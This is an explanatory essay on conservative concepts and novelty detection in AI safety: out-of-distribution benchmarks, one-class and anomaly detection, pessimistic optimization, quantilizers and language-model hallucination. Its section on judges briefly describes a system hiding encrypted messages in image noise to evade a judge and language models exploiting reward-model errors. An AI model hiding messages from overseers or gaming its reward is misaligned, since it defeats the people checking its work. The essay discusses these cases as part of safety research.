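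SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet-1K. If 41.6% of the images in OpenOOD's version are also familiar, a perfect detector would rank the other 58.4% as more novel than the ImageNet-1K test images but do no better than chance on the familiar ones, for an AUROC of about 79%. Averaging that with a perfect score on the other near-OOD set gives a maximum of about 90%. The best published result, 82.2%, would then be about 8 points below the maximum instead of 18.

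Bitterwolf and colleagues built that other set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images individually. The detectors' weaknesses are easier to see there. Mahalanobis distance with a large pretrained network had the lowest average FPR95 of the combinations they tried, but it still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network mostly classified as sea lions and which people also find hard to identify. It also accepted 73% of the chicken quesadillas (as burritos) and 84% of the donuts (as bagels), though people have little trouble recognizing donuts.

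They also tried artificial images that any detector ought to reject, such as an all-black frame. The Mahalanobis score worked well with one pretrained network, but with another it accepted every black, white and gray frame. A camera with its lens covered would produce such a frame, so an engineer can't assume that a detector that handles subtle novelties will also handle obvious ones.

Mislabeled test sets are still a problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a class from the training data inside another benchmark's "OOD" set. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326, much worse than guessing, to 0.911.

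### Whether the scores measure the right thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores based on logits or features don't measure what a user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits measure how undecided the classifier is between the labels it was trained on, and scores based on features measure how far the input is from the training data in the network's internal representation. The paper argues that no adjustment to the formulas will fix this, because training only on familiar classes doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Better test sets would not answer this objection.

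They demonstrate this with a network that recognized airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require knowing how cats differ from dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

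Logit scores can also make in-distribution inputs look out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably be undecided about them even though they come from the same source as its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues found that logit scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

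Li, Lu and colleagues give the "striped" category of Textures, on which logit scores did no better than guessing, as one example of overconfidence on novel inputs. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that this category often shows zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class, so some of the confident answers may have been right.

To estimate how well any feature-based score could perform, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. This "oracle" has information that a real detector would lack. They tested it on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes that resemble the old ones. Even with the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error (one minus its AUROC) was over 5%. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the oracle could only divide the features with a flat boundary,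 and a more flexible one might have separated some of the remaining images.

The gap between the oracle and the usable scores was larger than that, and irrelevant features explained much of it. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished the familiar images from a particular novel set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one novel set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing which novel inputs will appear.

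Irrelevant features can hide a relevant one. Suppose a tank classifier has 512 features that vary independently within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a familiar picture from its class average is then 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. Now suppose a picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day differs from ordinary pictures of Soviet tanks only in the brightness feature, by five standard deviations. The difference is obvious in that feature alone, but it adds only about 25 to the squared distance, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures would accept about 80% of these.

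Combining the two kinds of score did not reliably help, and models that estimate the density of the training data directly also have problems. Li, Lu and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but they don't offer one that works in general.

*Decodable but Not Detectable*, the most direct response so far, largely accepts the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues. It describes its own finding as complementary, because researchers can remove a training class from a test set, while the limit that Li, Lu and colleagues describe remains on clean data. *MOOD* (2026) also supports their argument, with tests of post-hoc detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had not trained on labeled novelties had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from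 random guessing.

One could defend the scores by arguing that users care less about where an input came from than about whether the answer is wrong. *MOOD* offers a little support for this argument, because withholding predictions for the inputs that looked most anomalous removed large errors somewhat more often than withholding predictions at random. That is useful for a materials scientist with a limited budget for checking predictions, but it is far from a guarantee against significant mistakes.

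### Training on outliers

If a classifier has no reason to learn how familiar things differ from everything else, engineers can give it one. In outlier exposure, they train on a second set of images that belong to none of the known classes, and reward the network for being undecided about them. The loss is

L = (ordinary loss on the training examples) + α · (loss on the outliers, with every class equally likely as the target),

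where α sets how much the outliers count.

In OpenOOD, training with outliers raised the near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 80.3% with plain MSP to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a similarity between the outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, training with outliers reached 81.4%, below the 82.4% that nearest-neighbor distance achieved without them. With ImageNet-200, near-OOD detection improved by 1.5 percentage points over MSP, and far-OOD detection got slightly worse. The first version of OpenOOD had allowed the outlier and test sets to share classes, which made the task ordinary classification.

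Outlier exposure can seriously reduce accuracy. When Li, Lu and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most sets of new classes, but accuracy fell by over ten percentage points on altered or newly collected images of the ten familiar classes. The network had learned to make low-confidence predictions for many images it could otherwise have labeled correctly.

Adding a "something else" class has a similar limit. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did not put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

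A million outlier photographs of cats and furniture would give the tank classifier no information about Soviet tanks on cloudy days. Photographs of those tanks would help, but engineers who knew to include them would already have found the ambiguity, and it would be better to label the pictures correctly than to use them as outliers.

### Pretraining and vision-language models

Large pretrained networks are more likely to represent the differences that a small classifier misses. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images, and can classify a picture by comparing it with the written name of each class. Some detectors also compare the picture with "negative texts", descriptions of things outside the known classes, and treat it as novel if it matches those better than the class names.

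Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP, without further training, was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at detecting far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP did worse than ordinary classifiers on NINCO. Later detectors improved on this. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.2% on NINCO and 96.7% on Textures. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its method separated handwritten digits perfectly and reached 91.8% on CIFAR-100, so near-OOD images are still harder to detect than far-OOD ones.

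It is unclear how much of this success comes from detecting novelty, because the "novel" classes may have been in the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. Li, Lu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on that collection were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, though their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such pretraining did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K covers than with the rest.

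CLIP learned from a vast number of captioned images from the internet, which probably included donuts and fur seals. When a detector combines a model like CLIP with CIFAR-10 or ImageNet labels, "novel" mostly means "not on the list of class names". Users often need to detect such inputs, but success at this is weak evidence of how the detector would handle inputs that were also missing from the pretraining data.

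Class names can also resolve an ambiguity in the pictures. If the engineers call their two classes "Soviet tank" and "American tank", the names indicate that the type of tank matters and the weather doesn't, so CLIP might label a cloudy Soviet tank correctly. The missing information would come from the name and the captions CLIP was trained on, so the method wouldn't help with a concept that has no familiar name.

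### Novelty and ambiguity

Even a perfect OOD detector would not identify inductive ambiguities. Suppose the tank classifier has learned the weather rule, and its features encode brightness but not tank type. A Soviet tank on a cloudy day then produces the same features as a US tank on a cloudy day, and therefore the same logits. All four scores match those of an ordinary picture from the training source, even though the training data don't determine the label. Simplicity bias makes this failure realistic.

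Suppose the network has just two features, one for tank type and one for brightness. Each is close to +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. A cloudy Soviet tank matches the average Soviet picture in type and the average US picture in brightness, so it differs from each by 2 in one feature, or 20 standard deviations. Its Mahalanobis score is about 400, compared with about 2 for an ordinary picture, so the system queries the user. But an oddly cropped photograph of a sunny Soviet tank could also get a high score, even though it isn't ambiguous, because the score measures how unusual a picture is without accounting for whether the unusual feature affects the correct label.

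Li, Lu and colleagues also criticize using epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which rule is right, to detect OOD inputs. They trained the last layer of a network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the posterior distribution over its weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and the network became worse at detecting other classes. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear but novel inputs would still exist.

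This is a good argument against using epistemic uncertainty to measure novelty, but it does not apply to ambiguity. More pictures of the old kind would fit the type rule and the weather rule equally well, so a posterior that included both would stay just as uncertain about a cloudy Soviet tank. Disagreement between rules is therefore closer to what MIRI asked for than any OOD score is, provided the rules include the right one.

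## Drawing a narrow boundary around the positive examples

A system that only classifies inputs can ask about the doubtful ones, but one that makes things also needs a category narrow enough that whatever it makes will be acceptable. Arbital illustrates the choice of category with an example in which somebody has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

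| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Accepts 7? | Accepts 9? | Accepts 9⁹⁹⁹? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

The first rule is the simplest, but it accepts 9⁹⁹⁹, which has little in common with the examples except being odd. The last rule is the narrowest and accepts nothing new. A conservative concept would be something like one of the two middle rules.

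Probability theory is one way to weigh narrowness against simplicity. If the positive examples are random draws from the category, a category with N members produces these four with probability (1/N)⁴. The examples are therefore (9/4)⁴, or about 26, times as likely under the bare list as under the nine odd numbers, and a learner will still prefer the odd numbers if it initially gave them more than 26 times the probability of the bare list. "Odd numbers up to a million" would need an initial probability about 2 × 10²⁰ times that of the bare list. But this reasoning fails when the examples are not random draws. If someone photographs Soviet tanks only in sunshine, the learner will conclude that sunshine is part of the concept.

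Readers of the Arbital page asked whether an ordinary classifier with a large penalty for false positives would be enough, and one suggested counting a false positive 100 times as heavily as a false negative. In the number example, a penalty of any size changes nothing, because "all odd numbers" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28. It has no false positives to penalize among the labeled examples, and the errors that matter are on inputs nobody has labeled.

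### The burrito and its picture

In Arbital's burrito problem, a learner sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other objects contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poisoned burritos. The designers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum and label it negative, but the learner might still accept one poisoned with ricin, and after a ricin example, one with radioactive iodine. A narrow rule is meant to make these extra examples unnecessary. None of the five good burritos is poisonous, so a rule that stays close to them in every respect would exclude even poisons the designers never thought of.

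A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical, so a boundary drawn around pictures would include both. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the pictures, as the system's model of the world represents them.

Taylor and colleagues sketched how a system might learn a goal of this kind. In their example, a camera, a scale and a person with a button all report whether there is food in a room. A system could satisfy all three with a printed photograph of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick played on the person. To prevent this, a person first puts a real sandwich in the room, and the designers record the state G that the system then believes the world to be in. The value of any other state S is

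U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖,

where φ is a short summary of a state, trained to predict future observations. Moving the camera would reveal that the photograph is flat, so φ should represent it differently from a sandwich. But φ might not distinguish a sandwich from a virtual reality that feeds the sensors exactly what a sandwich would. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly over time, so that the moment of entering the virtual reality gives it away, but they had not formalized the idea.

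### Learning from positive examples alone

One-class learning is the established method closest to a conservative concept. In its best-known form, the learner looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the positive examples:

minimize R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

Here c is the center, R is the radius, φ(xᵢ) is the list of features of example i, and n is the number of examples. The number ν, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of examples that may fall outside the sphere. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) uses a flat boundary in feature space instead of a sphere, but with the most common choice of features the two methods produce the same boundary.

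The boundary depends on the features. If the only feature of a number is its size, the smallest sphere around 3, 5, 13 and 19 has its center at 11 and a radius of 8, so it also includes 4 and 14. With a second feature that is 10 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the sphere includes exactly the odd numbers from 3 to 19. If the second feature is instead 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the sphere includes 4 and 14 again.

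Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) has a neural network learn the features. Its basic version fixes the center in advance and adjusts the network's weights W:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

The second term discourages large weights. A network that returns c for every input would reduce the first term to zero but accept everything. Designers can block the easiest ways of doing this, for example by removing the constants normally added in each layer. The objective still rewards the network for ignoring differences between positive examples, and it doesn't reward representing what separates them from everything else. A system that learns from five safe burritos may therefore discard the feature that would reveal a poison.

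### Inspecting factory products

Factories use this kind of learning to find defects, because they have many good products to photograph and cannot foresee every fault. The standard test has been MVTec AD, which covers 15 products and textures and has only defect-free images for training. *From Benchmarks to Reality*, a 2025 report on a detection challenge, calls this test nearly perfectly solved. In response, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight harder tasks, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and good products that vary widely. According to MVTec, the company behind both datasets, the test images also include lighting conditions that may be absent from the training set.

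In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained one leading method, INP-Former, on both datasets. It reconstructs each image from the normal patterns it finds in that image, and treats whatever it cannot reconstruct as a defect. Its AUROC for telling defective products from good ones was 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on MVTec AD 2.

The drop in locating defects is easy to overstate because researchers usually set different limits on false alarms for the two datasets. The usual measure, AU-PRO, is the average share of each defective region that a method finds, over thresholds that keep false alarms on normal pixels below the limit. That limit is 30% of normal pixels for the old dataset but usually only 5% for the new one. When Liang and Osorio Rivera used 30% for both, INP-Former's score fell from 95% on the old dataset to 55% on the new one. With the 5% limit, it scored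 27% on the new dataset. They also shrank each image to 392 by 392 pixels, which probably hid some of the smallest defects.

Specialized systems have improved quickly. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores the features of image patches from 16 good products and measures how far each patch of a new image is from its nearest stored neighbor. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) extends this method with a stronger pretrained network, a more varied set of stored features and artificial changes in brightness. The table gives F1 scores on the hidden test images, which combine the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the system marks. ISVL, an earlier challenge entry, builds largely on INP-Former.

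| System | Same lighting as in training | Familiar and new lighting mixed |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Under new lighting, MSFlow's score fell by more than half, but SuperADD's fell by only three points. The best systems still struggle mostly with telling subtle defects from normal variation, even under familiar light. SuperADD scored 88% on fabric and 12% on cans, where some scratches are barely visible to people. It also tends to miss absent parts, such as the contents of an empty vial, probably because it compares small areas separately and each area of an empty vial can look normal. For the same reason, a similar test might accept a burrito with no filling.

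Choosing how tight to make the boundary is also hard without examples of defects. SuperAD set a separate threshold for each product using labeled defects from the public test images. Roming and colleagues used only good products. They set aside an eighth of the training images, found the distance that 95% of the patches fell below, and multiplied it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5. The constant worked in their experiments, but it can't be derived from the good images.

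Changes unrelated to defects also lower performance on the older dataset. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing the backgrounds in MVTec AD lowered the performance of popular methods by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) reports that a method with an AUROC of 99.6% on MVTec AD reached only 81.3% on a new dataset with varied viewpoints and lighting. A boundary can therefore exclude normal objects because their background has changed, yet still include scratched ones.

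### When unfamiliar images look more probable

Another approach is to estimate the probability density p(x) of the positive examples and reject inputs where it is low. Modern generative models can estimate densities for images, and many researchers expected them to be less overconfident than classifiers.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which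 corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers. A threshold that rejected low-density images would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

Two other kinds of generative model and models trained on other images behaved the same way. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Images of a single uniform color had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

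The main explanation is that the house numbers have almost the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Suppose a model is a bell curve with variance σ², and the test data have the same mean but variance s². Their average log density is then

constant − s²/(2σ²),

which increases as s² shrinks. In SVHN the variance is between 11% and 21% smaller than in CIFAR-10, depending on the color channel. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation to show that a simplified version of Glow should prefer the house numbers whatever its learned weights. That would explain why averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Making images grayer also raised their density, as the formula predicts.

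A high density doesn't mean the model would often generate such an image. In a bell curve with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the center, but almost every random draw lands about √3,072, or 55, units away because there is vastly more volume at that distance than near the center. This suggests rejecting inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density, which researchers call a typicality test.

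Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that neither test can settle what is anomalous, even if the model has learned the true density exactly, because probability density depends on how one describes an object, even when the descriptions contain the same information. Suppose screwdrivers all have the same shape, and their lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 20 cm. If we describe them by length, a 20 cm screwdriver has the same density as a 10 cm one. If we describe them by volume, the 20 cm screwdriver has a quarter of the density, because a small change in length changes the volume of a long screwdriver more. If we describe them by how many fit end to end in a meter, it has four times the density.

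Almost any distribution can even be described in a way that makes its density equal everywhere. All inputs then get the same score, and the typicality test accepts everything. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, how an object is classified should not depend on a reversible change of description, and that tests based on density alone violate this principle.

One can reply that some descriptions are better than others, and that a sensible choice of features is a legitimate assumption. Le Lan and Dinh largely agree, but want engineers to state such assumptions explicitly. Another solution is to use the ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), where q describes the unusual things that might appear. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But then someone has to specify what unusual things look like, which the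 burrito's designers hoped to avoid.

### Searching inside the boundary

A detector on a production line checks whatever the machines produce, while MIRI's screwdriver maker searches for the cheapest or best object that its concept accepts. If a boundary wrongly accepts one in a million bad designs, a detector that sees a thousand of them will probably make no mistake. A search through a billion will find about a thousand that the boundary accepts, and will choose one of them if it is the cheapest. Taylor and colleagues suggested generating new objects that match the examples in their most important features, with anomaly detection as a further check. They warned that the network extracting those features might itself accept strange objects.

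Later methods make the learned score pessimistic where the data are thin. Conservative objective models address design problems in which engineers have a fixed set of designs x with measured qualities y and must propose a better one. They train a score f with the loss

L = average over the data of ½(f(x) − y)² + α · (average of f over the search's proposals − average of f over the data).

The second term lowers the score of whatever the optimizer is currently proposing. If f could take any value for each design separately, the best solution would be

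f(x) = y(x) − α(μ(x)/D(x) − 1),

where y(x) is the average measured quality, and μ(x) and D(x) are how often the design occurs among the proposals and in the data. With α = 0.1, a design equally common in both keeps its score, and one that is 200 times as common among the proposals loses 19.9 points. A design absent from the data has no lower limit on its score, which would rule out the sixth burrito along with the poisoned one. In practice f is a neural network that gives similar designs similar scores, so the network's notion of similarity determines which new designs are acceptable.

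Offline reinforcement learning applies the same idea to actions. An agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot try anything out. Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a plan π, and let u(π) be a limit on how far that estimate can be from the true value V(π). A pessimistic agent chooses the plan that maximizes

V̂(π) − u(π).

If the limits are correct, the chosen plan is worse than any other plan π by at most 2u(π). The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best plan that the record covers thoroughly. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 8 and a limit of 1, and a strange one has an estimate of 12 and a limit of 10. The agent subtracts each limit from its estimate, getting 7 and 2, and picks the familiar plan, which is certain to be worth at least 7.

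This guarantee holds under any amount of search, but only if u is correct for every plan the search can reach. Engineers often estimate u from the disagreement among several models, which misses errors that all the models share. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, directly lowers the value of actions that are rare in the record instead of estimating u.

A penalty for leaving known behavior limits the search in another way. In the language model experiments by Coste and colleagues, a small penalty of this kind removed the over-optimization that remained after they combined reward models. If the penalty has weight β and uses the standard measure of distance between distributions (the KL divergence), the ideal trained model produces an answer x with probability proportional to

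π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and r is the learned reward. Suppose β = 1 and the original model gives a harmful answer once in a billion times. If the reward wrongly favors that answer by 10 points over all others, the trained model gives it about once in 45,000 times. If the reward favors it by 30 points, the trained model gives it almost every time. So the penalty is a reliable protection only if the reward's errors are small compared with β.

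A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015, has a firmer limit. It ranks possible actions by their chance of success and picks one at random from the top 1%, as measured by a distribution of ordinary actions, so no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution. If one ordinary screwdriver design in a million is dangerous, the quantilizer picks a dangerous one at most once in 10,000 picks, however badly it ranks them. Taylor and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is still good enough for the task. A rate of one in 10,000 is also too high for a system that makes a million screwdrivers, since it allows about 100 dangerous ones.

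### Whether a good judge would be enough

Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", objected to the burrito page soon after it appeared. Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. He felt hopeless about the first, in which the designers show the system some burritos and hope that it extends the concept to new cases as they intended. In the second, a burrito is whatever an actual judging process would recognize as one, given enough time, and the only worry is that the system makes mistakes.

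In the second situation, Christiano saw little need for research on conservative concepts. If a learner can represent "definitely a burrito", it can use that concept to make things the judge will certainly approve, and so earn a high reward. Ordinary training should then teach the learner to behave cautiously without a special method for drawing narrow boundaries. He accepted that building a good enough judge would require solving several big research problems.

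Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of MIRI's agenda, replied that extending a concept cautiously from a few burritos seemed much easier than defining an ideal judge, which might have to know about every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that the system could not tamper with and that unfamiliar poisons could not fool.

Christiano answered that the difficulty depended on how powerful the judge had to be. If it only needed to be modestly more capable than the burrito maker, the problem looked manageable, because the judge could evaluate a random 1% of burritos, using 50 times as much computation on each as the maker had, and increase total computation by only about half. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but wasn't certain. He also conceded that just asking the judge for a verdict would not work,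 and called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem in his approach.

Taylor and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is enough for a judge to be somewhat smarter than the system it evaluates. Plagiarizing a novel may be easier for a program than detecting the plagiarism is for a cleverer reader. A system that draws cats could hide an encrypted message in what looks like random noise in the image, and a judge without the key could not tell it from real noise. One of Christiano's proposals was to have the system submit a report with its work, such as a list of the books that a story draws on. Taylor and colleagues thought this worth pursuing, but did not know what form of report would reveal a kind of misconduct that nobody had anticipated.

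In the later CoinRun experiments, agents that could have learned to go for the coin learned to run to the right instead, although the reward was correct throughout training. The existence of a suitable concept therefore did not ensure that the agents would use it. But moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped considerably, which supports Christiano's view that a learner can find the right concept by itself if the judge sees some of the cases where the concepts differ.

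Those cases have to come up before the mistakes become costly. If a maker started poisoning every burrito, and the judge checked a random 1% before anyone ate them, customers would receive an average of 99 poisoned burritos before the judge caught one. That many mistakes may be tolerable with coins in a game, but MIRI wanted no significant mistakes after a certain point.

Experience with reward models supports Yudkowsky's concern about the judge. Language models learned to exploit their reward models' errors, even when several reward models scored each answer. However, these judges were fixed networks that imitated human verdicts, and they were less capable than the process Christiano had in mind. The results therefore leave open whether anyone can build a strong enough judge.

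### Dangerous instances inside a narrow concept

Arbital applies conservatism to plans as well as products. A conservative system asked for a burrito would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build molecular machines to assemble one. If an unusual step had large advantages, the system could flag it for a person to check. The page does not claim that this makes a system safe, since a machine that must make people smile and uses only familiar means might give them heroin.

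Yudkowsky's caveat about strong search applies here too, since such a search may still find the few dangerous instances inside a conservative concept. The page suggests that the definition of "conservative" could itself exclude them. Suppose only one burrito that the concept accepts costs less than a cent to make. The system would reject that burrito as unusual because no other has the property the search selects for. Yudkowsky points out that this is difficult too, because anything the system plans is already unusual in having been planned by the system.

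## Language models and questions they cannot answer

It is difficult to compare a new input with a large language model's training data, because developers train the model on much of the public internet and nobody can say exactly what that data leaves out. Most prompts are easy to answer even though almost every one is a new sequence of words. But some ordinary-looking questions have no answer in the training data. A question about Albert Einstein's birthday is nearly the same as one about an obscure mathematician's, but the data may contain only Einstein's.

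Unfamiliar prompts cause some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare enough in training text to mislead some models. But a prompt's novelty is a poor guide to whether a model has an answer, so researchers usually study whether the model can tell that it lacks one and whether it then says so, since it may not.

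### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical distribution of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Given an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, it labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and m is the share of statements the classifier mislabels, then

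err ≥ 2m − (two corrections).

The corrections are small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model is roughly calibrated. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, and no pattern connects the date to the person's name. For people missing from the training data, the classifier can do little better than chance. So m is close to ½, and nearly all the dates the model gives are wrong.

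They estimate how often this happens using a method of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next item in a series has not appeared before is roughly the share of past items that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

A language model can avoid hallucinating if it is allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. It would be safe because it does very little, like the system that can make only the scanned screwdrivers.

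The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. These tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a model that is 10% sure of a date can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing a hallucination.

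They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

so answering pays only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
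|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

This removes the incentive to guess, but it only helps if the model's confidence is accurate. It would also be hard to extend to MIRI's standard. If users could accept only one wrong answer in a million, the penalty for an error would have to be 999,999 points, and checking whether the model's confidence was accurate at that level would require millions of test questions.

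### Asking the model for a probability

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, tests two versions of this. In the first, P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that the answer is correct. In the second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model is trained further to predict whether it will get a question right, without considering any particular answer.

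Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, gave encouraging results on a range of other tasks. P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer, rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source material, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, where users would need it most. Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models, including an early version of GPT-4, are often well calibrated but may not be after reinforcement learning.

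### Comparing several answers

Another approach looks at how much a model's answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concentrate on what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The main experiments used ten answers.
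2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Calculate the probability P(c) of each group c, and then the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

If the model's probabilities aren't available, P(c) can simply be the share of answers in each group. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose it answers ten times and never uses the same wording twice. With logarithms to base 2, some possible results are:

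| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All say G12C | 3.32 | 0 |
| Six say G12C and four say G12D | 3.32 | 0.97 |
| Each names a different target | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| All say G12D | 3.32 | 0 |

Entropy over wordings can't distinguish these cases. Semantic entropy picks out the two in which the model's answer is arbitrary, but it gives the same score to a model that is always right and one that is always wrong.

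Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). It is therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, but it would still miss many wrong ones. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the results might differ with current models.

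Farquhar and colleagues extended the method to longer texts by splitting them into single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, generated questions that each claim might answer, and checked whether GPT-4's new answers agreed with the claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

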